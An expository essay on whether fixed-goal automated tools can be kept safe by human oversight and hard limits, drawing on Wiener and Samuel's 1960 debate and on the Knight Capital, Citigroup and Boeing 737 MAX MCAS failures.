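# Whether widely used tools that cannot revise their goals can be safe

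## The argument that a tool cannot correct itself, and the reply

Tools do much of today's routine work. A tool, in this sense, is a system that carries out a task set by people and works toward a fixed goal, meaning an instruction, target or measure that it cannot change while it works. Thermostats are tools, and so are programs that score loan applications or trade shares. Engineers and philosophers have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether fixed goals make machines safe. Some argue that a machine with no aims of its own will never turn against its owners, and that people can always switch it off. Critics reply that such a machine carries out a mistaken order just as it would a sound one, and that if it is fast or exists in many copies, it can do so on a vast scale before anyone steps in.

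### Wiener's warning and Samuel's answer

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave the warning its best-known early form. His article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, disputed the assumption that because people build machines, they can interfere with them whenever they like.

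Wiener objected that a machine can outpace its makers without being cleverer than they are. Over a limited range of work it acts faster and more precisely than people do, and they may understand what it did only long after it has finished. In theory the machine stays open to human criticism, but the criticism can arrive too late to matter. Wiener compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

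An off switch does not solve the problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because the brain gets no reliable information about the body's position. Someone in charge of a fast machine who has a working switch but no information is in much the same state.

The clearest example in the article is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. These events are slow by the standards of electronics, and the owner could have shut the factory on any day of those six months. He didn't because he lacked news of the market, or perhaps the habit of checking it.

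The order to maximise output was an instruction error, which is a mistake in what people tell a system to do or bad data they tell it to trust. Output was a substitute measure, something easy to measure that stands in for what people want, in this case profit. The period when the owner didn't know about the error is the detection time, which runs from the first wrong action until someone recognises the error.

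Wiener had held this view for a decade. In a 1949 draft for the *New York Times*, described in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". In *God and Golem, Inc*, a few years after the *Science* article, he added that people usually reach a goal by comparing their progress at each stage with what they expected, so they can turn back halfway. If the feedback runs entirely inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, they can no longer turn back. Wiener would have hated to ride on the first trial of a self-regulating car without a handle for taking over.

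Wiener's 1960 article discussed checkers programs at IBM that learned from experience and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. He took this as a sign that machines can escape their makers' full control. Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher behind the programs, replied in *Science* in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of his reply. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from these by rules the programmer also wrote.

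This was a fair answer, for the machines of 1960, to the idea that machines might develop a will. It doesn't answer the bottle factory example, because people can build their own mistakes into a machine. The problem is Samuel's phrase "as specified in advance". The owner intended profit but specified output, and the factory followed the specification. If every result traces back to the programmer's instructions, the bad ones do too. The subsidiary intentions add a smaller problem, because a rule can have consequences that its author never worked out. Wiener had noted that the checkers programs used tactics nobody foresaw.

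Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. Two years later, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence*. In draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and objected to blaming the computer for human failings. Yet he also endorsed Wiener's earlier remark that the danger in machines is merely "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is very close to the worry about instruction errors. The two men seem to have disagreed less about how machines work than about how much harm human mistakes can do when machines carry them out.

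Others who shared Samuel's view compared computers to household objects. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a press feature that included an interview with Wiener, a Dr. Fano likened the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would think of banning. But a knife stops when the hand stops, while the bottle factory keeps running after its owner has gone home, so a single mistake can ruin even a responsible owner.

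### Correcting an error and questioning an order

An obvious objection to the claim that a tool cannot correct itself is that a thermostat does little else. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, the organisational theorist Chris Argyris (1982) used the thermostat to distinguish two kinds of correction. A thermostat set to keep a room at 68 degrees turns the heat on and off as the temperature drifts. Argyris called this single-loop learning, because nothing in the process tests whether the setting is right. In double-loop learning, the thermostat would also evaluate whether 68 was the right setting.

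Suppose a tenant who wants 68 degrees types 86 by mistake. The thermostat responds only to the difference between the setting and the room temperature. Once the room reaches 86, the thermostat detects no error to correct, though the room is 18 degrees hotter than the tenant wanted. A more accurate thermostat would only hold the room at 86 more steadily.

Changing the 86 would be goal revision, which means changing the goal itself rather than how a system pursues it. (The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related distinction between two kinds of intelligence.) A system can learn a great deal without goal revision. The game-playing machines that Wiener described improved by going back over past games and adjusting the weight they gave to lost pieces or to mobility, but they never adjusted what counted as winning. Wiener wrote that a machine set to play a war game for victory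 will pursue victory under the rules even if that exterminates its own side, unless somebody has written survival into the definition of victory.

To question its order, a machine would need reflection, the ability to examine its own goals and conduct and to stop or change them. In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists Peter Lewis and Stefan Sarkadi (2023) argue that automated decisions go wrong in such peculiar ways because machines lack this ability. One of their examples is a recruiting tool at Amazon that learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender for technical jobs. A human recruiter can wonder whether a shortlist is fair, but the tool could not consider the social consequences of its choices and therefore "stood no chance at stopping or correcting itself". Lewis and Sarkadi say that neural networks trained on historical data learn to repeat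 what people have done, whether or not people should have done it.

The example only partly supports the argument. People made the past decisions, and they produced a worrying pattern even though they were fully able to reflect. People also stopped the tool, which could not stop itself. According to the headline of the news report that Lewis and Sarkadi cite, Amazon ditched it.

Lewis and Sarkadi describe four tiers of reflective system. A system on the lowest tier has models of itself and of others, runs what-if tests on each action it is about to take, and blocks some of them. A system on the second tier also learns new models from experience. On the third tier, a system can propose several different ways forward, including safe ways of backing out of a problem, and on the fourth it can rework its own models and so change how it reflects. A system can block an action without being able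 to revise its goals. For example, a recruiting program on the lowest tier might block a skewed shortlist but be unable to change the criteria it uses to judge candidates.

Even the refusal would depend on a model of the relevant norms, which people would have to supply or the system would have to learn, and either method could introduce another mistake. Lewis and Sarkadi acknowledge that reflective AI is no silver bullet and insist that humans remain responsible. Their claim that mainstream AI lacked reflection altogether dates from April 2023 and rests on the designs they reviewed then, so it is a poor guide to the AI agents of 2026. The argument about stopping still applies to tools, which by definition have no say in their goals.

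The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos summarized the worry in 2015. UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that people fear computers will get too smart and take over the world, but the real problem is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Financial Sense's *One Algorithm to Rule Them All* reports his reasoning that computers already make many decisions for people, so people are better off if the computers are more intelligent. Domingos was asking for better tools, since he saw AI as an extension of human intelligence and could think of no reason to build systems with separate goals.

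But "stupid" covers more than one defect, and some are easier to fix with better engineering than others. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, also attributes the danger to machines that are too dumb. It proposes giving each AI system a model of its own limits, so that it can alert users when a task falls outside them. That should help when a medical program encounters a disease it cannot diagnose, but it would do nothing for the bottle factory, because making bottles is well within the factory's abilities.

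### The two arguments step by step

The case against widely used tools with fixed goals goes like this:

1. People make mistakes when they write instructions, choose measures and supply data.
2. A tool checks its work only against its instruction, so it cannot detect a mistake in the instruction.
3. Speed and copying multiply the mistake, since the tool repeats it in every case it applies to, and every copy does the same.
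4. People notice late.
5. So a widely used tool can do great harm before anyone corrects it.

People make mistakes, and a tool by definition cannot detect them. The point about copies is stronger than it first appears. If a thousand clerks work from a badly written rule, they will read it in different ways, a few will complain, and the odd results will stand out against the others. A thousand copies of one program get the same cases wrong in the same way, so comparing their results does not reveal the error.

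The weakest step is the claim that people notice late, because it is about how people behave and Wiener supported it with a story rather than evidence. Argyris supplies a mechanism. Large organisations practise what he calls management by exception, in which managers hear about the work only when results depart from a standard. When the standard is wrong, bad results meet it as well as good ones, and managers hear about neither. The bottle factory's production figures, for example, would have looked very good every month. Argyris also describes a newspaper whose top managers hoped that a tighter financial information system would cure their infighting. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones were now hidden in the new system. This is a single case, and Argyris had advised on it himself, but it fits the pattern.

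Overseers may also notice a problem late because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An overseer with this bias may have all the information Wiener asked for and still leave the machine running.

The reply accepts most of this and disputes where it leads:

1. People who watch a tool can see effects that its instruction leaves out, so they can recognise a mistake that the tool cannot.
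2. Once they recognise it they can stop the tool, which has no aim of its own that would lead it to resist.
3. Until they do, limits on what the tool can do, how fast, in how many places and with how much at stake will cap the damage.
4. So people can keep the harm from a mistaken instruction small enough to bear.

The reply depends on two safeguards, human oversight and limited scope. Human oversight means that people watch a system and can correct or stop it. Limited scope means restricting a tool's powers, speed, reach and stakes. Proposals for "tool AI", which would keep even very capable AI systems to the role of tools, rest on much the same hope.

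The strongest point in the reply is that a tool does not resist correction. Someone can simply turn down a thermostat set to 86, whereas a system able to revise its goals might revise them for the worse. There is also some reason to think people can notice a tool's errors in time. According to *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a moonrise and a flock of geese have each set off missile early-warning systems, and in those systems a person stood between the alarm and any retaliation. The same article describes the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of 1983 to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Its lasers would have had to fire within seconds of a launch, which left no time for a person to check anything. Oversight can work only where people can detect an error before the tool does serious harm.

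Wiener was also sceptical of relying on built-in protection. A failsafe device makes a foreseen failure harmless, as when a pump breaks down by emptying itself instead of exploding. Wiener thought such devices useful against dangers people already understand, but of very little value against dangers they have not recognised. Most instruction errors are not recognised in advance. But his objection has less force against limits on reach. If a program runs at only five sites, its mistakes stay at those sites, even if nobody foresaw them.

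It also matters whether a tool has hard limits, which are built-in restrictions the operator cannot override, or only warnings, which the operator can dismiss. A hard limit that shut down the bottle factory once 50,000 unsold bottles had piled up would have saved the owner without his having to understand anything. If a red warning light came on instead, he might well stop noticing it after a few weeks.

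### Counting the wrong actions

A rough formula brings the two arguments onto the same ground:

wrong actions = actions per hour per site × sites × error rate × hours until stopped

The hours until stopped are the detection time plus the time people then take to act. Because the formula multiplies its factors, a tenfold cut in any one of them cuts the total tenfold.

A hypothetical program makes 1,000 decisions an hour at each of 500 sites and gets 1 in 200 wrong, which adds up to 2,500 wrong decisions an hour. If somebody notices after 48 hours and stops the program at once, it will have made 120,000 wrong decisions. The owners could instead use a staged release, which means giving a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. With 5 sites in the first stage, the program would make 1,200 wrong decisions in the same 48 hours. To do as well with all 500 sites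 running, someone would have to catch the error in about 29 minutes.

Five hundred clerks working in shifts around the clock, each making 10 decisions an hour under the same mistaken rule, would also make 1,200 wrong decisions in 48 hours. On this count, the first stage slows the program to the pace of an office, although the clerks might have started to complain by the second morning.

The example may overstate the benefit of staged release, because it assumes that people notice errors just as quickly when there are fewer of them. Suppose one wrong decision in 1,000 leads to a complaint, and nobody investigates until 120 complaints have come in. That takes 48 hours with 500 sites and 200 days with 5, but the program makes 120,000 wrong decisions either way. A small first stage helps only if someone deliberately examines its results before allowing the wider release.

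An error rate of 1 in 200 can also mislead, because an instruction error tends to affect the same kind of case each time rather than being spread evenly over everyone. The program might be right about almost everybody and wrong about every applicant with two surnames. Each site would then report 99.5 percent accuracy, and the affected applicants might be too few at any one site to attract attention.

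A count of wrong actions also doesn't measure harm. A spam filter can misplace 120,000 messages and do little harm, whereas a single wrong launch order could kill everyone. So limited scope has to cover the stakes of each action as well as the number of sites and the speed.

For any real failure, then, we need to find out whether the instruction, the data or the measure was wrong, and how fast and how far the error spread. We also need to know who noticed it, what they saw that the tool could not detect, and whether a person or a limit someone had built in beforehand stopped it.

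## Trading programs: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Share trading is a good test of the two arguments because the programs are fast, losses are measured in dollars, and regulators publish detailed accounts of what went wrong. In 2012 a program at the American broker Knight Capital turned 212 small orders into a loss of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Ten years later a trader at Citigroup in London entered an order thousands of times too large, and the bank lost about a tenth as much. The difference was due in good part to limits that people had built in beforehand, and partly to luck.

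### How 212 orders became 4 million trades

Knight, based in Jersey City, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The fullest account of its failure is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the case against the firm by the American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

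The program at fault was an order router. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, for example, the router took this "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought them all. An old function of the router, Power Peg, counted the shares bought so far and stopped sending child orders once the count matched the parent order.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence so that another application could use it, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would send child orders without stopping if anything switched it on.

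This did no harm for seven years. In July 2012, Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was to open on August 1. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody did. The firm had installed the code in stages, a few servers at a time, but the exchange's program hadn't opened yet, so the early stages could hardly have revealed the missing code.

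On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for each parent order long after that order had been filled. That morning, 212 customer orders went through Power Peg and produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per order and about 1,500 per second.

By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares that no customer wanted and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so the firm was partly trading against its own effect on prices. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Shareholders lost 70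 percent of their equity, according to *Schapiro*, a trade-press report on the aftermath in Financial Planning.

Nobody at Knight in 2012 wanted the router to do what it did. Its instruction was nine years out of date, and the part that should have ended it was gone. But the router did not need the ability to question its goal to avoid the disaster. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but nothing passed this on to the router. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Such a control is simple, and it could have exposed the problem almost at once. This router fits the claim that a tool cannot detect a mistake in its instruction, but people could have given it a further instruction that caught the mistake.

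### What Knight's staff saw and did

Knight's staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, naming the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. The SEC says a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the event. That is probably right, though it is easier to say now that we know which emails mattered.

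Soon after the open, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. They could tell that something was wrong but not what it was. Knight's position monitor gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits on each account, so users had to know them already. In heavy trading it also lagged and gave wrong figures. Several sources fed the account, and staff could not quickly tell where the new positions were coming from.

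The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. Knight's unwanted position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so enforcing the limit would have stopped the router in about a second. A workable limit might have had to be higher, because the account also held positions from other sources, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router in under a minute and a half. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, since it already had them for certain strategies of one trading group.

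Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a sensible first guess, since the newest change is often the cause. But those servers also still held the old Power Peg code, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so it started running there too. According to the SEC order, this "worsened the problem", but the order does not specify how much of the loss came from the attempted repair.

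The reply assumes that people who recognise a mistake will stop the tool. Knight's staff tried to understand the mistake first, while the router made 1,500 trades a second, although they didn't need a diagnosis to disconnect it. The SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and they had none.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend disaster drill after the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. By then, a federal rule required brokers to have controls that block orders beyond a preset capital limit. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under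 that rule.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London trading arm had several of the limits that Knight lacked. The two British regulators that fined it, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, each published a detailed account titled *Final Notice* (2024). Readers can use these accounts to follow the mistaken order through each control.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly, which had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. At about $7,684 a unit, this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

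One field on the screen normally showed the number of units multiplied by the price of the index, which would have revealed the mistake. The price feed was down that morning, so the system used a price of minus 1 and the field showed minus 58 million. That looked right to the trader, who meant to sell $58 million of shares. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader checked only this one.

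At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the warnings, and chose to override them. A warning that the whole basket exceeded $100 million was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no figure because market data was lacking.

The override did not affect the hard limits, which blocked any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. These limits removed $248 billion from the basket. The trader then clicked "OK" to confirm the remaining orders in a final pop-up, which showed their value as about $196 billion.

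The orders then reached Citigroup's electronic trading system, which rejected seven of them because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday. An algorithm received the remaining $189 billion of orders and split each one into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, in proportion to the stock's usual trading volume at each time. While it was selling, automatic controls suspended most of the orders, many because messages were going out too fast.

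At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade properly. The screen showed a position of minus $800 million, and becoming more negative, when it should have shown plus $1.075 billion. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. The table lists the amounts involved, using the FCA's rounded figures.

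| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
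| Actually sold, in just under 14 minutes | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

### What each safeguard achieved

The warnings did not stop the trade, and people on this desk had good reason to take the pop-up lightly. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader there had explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. In August of that year, the bank's internal auditors had reported that nobody checked whether traders in the region were right to override such warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the pop-up's design, which let traders click through without reading, and a shorter list would surely have been better. Even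 so, the final confirmation showed one correct but absurd number, which was visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked through that too. This failure counts against warnings more than the 711 messages do, because redesigning the list would not have fixed it.

The monitoring staff didn't stop the orders either. The desk that normally watched such orders was on leave, and had handed over eight minutes earlier to a team that mostly dealt with outside clients. In six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on that team's screen, and nobody passed them on. As prices dropped, the team phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why, but didn't connect the fall to the bank's own order. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out nearly all the alerts. That team emailed about the orders at 09:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled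 them, and followed up four hours later. Public holidays make monitoring harder, but it still needs to catch mistakes made on those days.

The hard limits did much better, since they removed more than half of the basket without relying on anyone's attention. But they applied to each stock separately, so $196 billion got through in pieces that were each small enough to pass. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the whole basket since May 2013. In 2022 that limit was $4 billion, which would have cancelled the entire order. London introduced the same limit on 13 May 2022, eleven days after the incident.

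A $4 billion limit would still let large errors through. The trader meant to sell $58 million of shares, so a basket 60 times too large would have passed. The $1.4 billion of shares that reached the market was well below the limit, although selling that much over a whole day would presumably have moved prices less than selling it in 14 minutes.

A hard limit also stays hard only if people maintain it and traders cannot raise it themselves. One control in Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the turbulence of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. On the day of the error, the control caught only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. In another system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum size about 985 times in roughly a year without the required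 approval, and 31 of those changes raised it.

Citigroup had a failure very like Knight's a year before the basket. In January 2021 the business asked its programmers to switch off some duplicate checks, and a bug caused this to disable the control against repeated orders as well. That May, a single client order began to generate about 600 orders a second. Citigroup's monitoring raised no alert, because its alerts came from the disabled control. An exchange noticed the repeated orders, and by the time support staff had cancelled the client's order, the router had produced 1,066,493 copies. Automatic limits can fail without warning, and the people who rely on them may then be worse informed than if they had never had them.

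The slow selling schedule has received less attention than the missing limit, but it may have mattered as much. Traders use such schedules to avoid moving the price against themselves, and this one happened to leave time for a person to step in. Together with the suspensions, it limited sales from the $189 billion order to about $100 million a minute, and the algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of the order when the trader cancelled it. Knight's unwanted position grew faster, by nearly $150 million a minute, although it came from 212 small orders.

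A person did eventually stop the error, as the reply predicts, by noticing something that the tool could not. The order system had a valid instruction to sell 58 million units, but the trader knew roughly what the position should look like and could compare the screen with that expectation, much as Wiener described. However, the trader found the error while checking something else. Both of the teams whose job was to watch had missed it, so this should not count as a success for organised human oversight. At the same pace, another hour would have meant about $6 billion more in sales.

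### Trading halts

A firm's limits protect the market only if the firm sets them well. Exchanges also have their own limits, which apply regardless of who made a mistake or whether anyone did.

The shortest of these pauses was most famously used on 6 May 2010, during the flash crash. The Dow Jones index fell 9 percent in about ten minutes and then quickly recovered, according to TD Ameritrade (2020). At the time, a halt of the whole stock market required a 10 percent fall, so none occurred. But CME, the Chicago exchange group where futures on the S&P 500 share index trade, had an automatic pause. According to CME Group's testimony that month, the futures price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, and the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed,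 the gap was back to a quarter of a point, and the price then rose by more than 40 points.

The pause guards against a chain reaction of sales. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. According to FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the pause interrupts this cascade and lets new orders arrive. It can work even though five seconds is much too short for anyone to find out what has gone wrong. Its designers had to foresee a runaway price but not the cause, so Wiener's doubts about failsafe devices only partly apply to it.

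CME Group (2010) credited the pause, its own product, with the rally that followed. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee to the regulators agreed the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news. Regulators' staff found that far fewer orders were waiting in the futures market after the pause than before. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single episode cannot show how far prices would have fallen without it. The pause also didn't undo the damage elsewhere, and exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

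Within months American regulators were also testing five-minute halts for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved by 10 percent in five minutes. Knight's router soon triggered halts of this kind. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, said in a statement reproduced by CMS (2012), a law firm, that the new single-stock halts had helped to limit the effects of the incident. They presumably helped other investors more than they helped Knight, which still lost $460 million.

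Current American rules, set out in the SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, can halt trading in a single stock or across the whole market. Each stock has a price band around its average over the previous five minutes. For most shares the band extends 5, 10 or 20 percent above and below that average, and trades outside it cannot go through. If the price reaches the edge and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. A 20 percent fall at any hour closes the market for the day. Futures on the index now halt for these falls only when the stock market does, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

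The United States had one market-wide halt in 1997 and no more until March 2020, when it had four. South Korea has used them much more often recently. Its thresholds are falls of 8, 15 and 20 percent, and trading stops for 20 minutes at the first two, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). A separate measure temporarily restricts program trading when futures prices swing sharply. The main Korean index triggered a halt on 28 July 2026 and another the next day, the eighth of the year, The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports. Investors were selling chip shares, partly because they doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off. This could happen without any program malfunctioning, and the selling resumed after the first halt. Halts depend only on price, so the same rule applies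 whether a fall results from a typing error or a change in investors' opinions.

A serious error can also fail to trigger a market-wide halt. The 4 percent fall after Citigroup's mistake was too small to trigger one under either the American or the Korean rules. Knight's router was buying some stocks and selling others, so much of its effect would have cancelled out in an index. Its trades nearly bankrupted the firm without coming close to triggering a halt.

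## The flight control program on the Boeing 737 MAX

Citigroup had hard limits to fall back on, but the designers of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight control program on Boeing's 737 MAX, counted on pilots to correct it within seconds. MCAS played a part in two crashes less than five months apart. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the crashes killed all 346 people on board, and a diver died during the search for the first aircraft.

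### How MCAS worked

The MAX was a new version of a jet that dated from 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, reviewed the design after the crashes. It explains that the new engines made the control column feel too light in some unusual manoeuvres, such as when the plane was close to a stall (FAA, 2020). In a stall, the wings lose lift because the angle at which they meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. American rules require the pilot to feel firm resistance when pulling back on the column in these conditions, and Boeing added MCAS to provide it.

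The original version worked like this:

1. A vane on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. The plane had one on each side, but on any given flight MCAS used only one of them.
2. If a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees a second.
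3. The pilots could interrupt or reverse this with switches on the control wheel that also moved the stabilizer.
4. When they released the switches, MCAS reset. If the reading was still high five seconds later, it pushed the nose down again.

A full movement took about nine seconds. The reset made sense only if pilots who used the switches always brought the stabilizer all the way back. If they brought it only partway back, the next activation started from a position further nose-down than the last. Two full activations without correction were enough to reach the nose-down limit.

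On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column blocked any electric movement of the stabilizer in the nose-down direction. This hard limit would have helped on the MAX, but Boeing disabled it whenever MCAS was active because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

Boeing wanted MCAS to lower the nose when the wing was near a stall, but programmed it to do so when the vane's reading was high. Those conditions match only while the vane is accurate. A bent or badly calibrated vane can still have good wiring, in which case the computer labels its readings valid. The FAA calls such readings "valid erroneous" data. If the false reading was high, MCAS would lower the nose of a plane in normal flight, as its instruction required, without any part of the program malfunctioning. The second vane could have exposed the error, but MCAS did not use that vane's readings.

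### Two Lion Air flights

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left vane's sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop in Florida had calibrated it wrongly. A test after installation should have revealed the error. The mechanic reported a satisfactory result but recorded no values, and the photographs offered as proof did not show that aircraft's test.

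That evening another crew flew the plane to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated at take-off and did not stop. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned that the plane was diving. After MCAS had activated 12 times over 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's motor. For the rest of the roughly 90-minute flight, the crew adjusted the stabilizer by turning its wheel by hand.

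Up to this point human oversight had worked. But the captain's written report listed only three instrument messages and lights. It left out the stick shaker and the use of the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. Mechanics in Jakarta flushed an air-pressure line, cleaned a connector, ran tests and returned the plane to service, and the next crew had no way of knowing what the first had learned.

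Lion Air flight 610 took off at about 6:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel lifted. Two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which disabled MCAS for nearly three minutes. Nothing on the cockpit recording suggests that the pilots knew why it had stopped. The crew then retracted the flaps a second time, and between 6:25:27 and the end of the recording at 6:31:54, MCAS activated 26 times, or about once every 15 seconds.

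The captain kept bringing the stabilizer back for more than five minutes and held the plane near 5,000 feet. At 6:30:48 he asked the first officer to take over, without having told him about these corrections. The first officer's own corrections were too short. On the cockpit scale, where 0 is fully nose-down, the stabilizer went from 5.4 to 0.3 in less than a minute. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, well above the 75 pounds that the rules allow for short efforts, but the plane dived into the Java Sea, killing everyone on board.

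MCAS undid the captain's corrections more than 20 times, although tools are supposed to be correctable. Each correction restarted it, because it reset whenever the captain released the trim switches. Indonesian investigators noted that the crew could have ended the cycle by leaving those switches alone, but a pilot in a diving plane would be unlikely to try that. The captain could reverse each movement, but the program's instruction stayed in force until someone used the cutout switches.

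### What Boeing expected of pilots

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabilizer movement and respond within three seconds, a figure taken from FAA guidance. It also assumed that they would then return the stabilizer fully to its proper position. On that basis Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

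This rating had a large effect on the design because a failure with major effects may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but one with hazardous effects at most once in 10 million. The Indonesian investigators estimated that vane failures on the MAX occurred about once in a million hours, so a single vane was reliable enough for the first rating but ten times too unreliable for the second. The analysis relied on the pilots' expected reaction in place of a second sensor, although the pilots were supposed to be an extra layer of protection.

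The simulator tests behind the rating were too mild. Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests at low speed. In the simulator, pilots faced a false movement of 0.6 degrees but never one of 2.5. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to undo each movement completely.

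On both Lion Air flights the pilots pulled back on the column within about three seconds, so the three-second assumption was close to correct. But they were responding to the falling nose and the heavy column, and had not yet worked out the cause. The crew that did work it out took more than 70 times as long as the assumption allowed, even though they had a third pilot to help and had talked to the mechanic about the new sensor before take-off.

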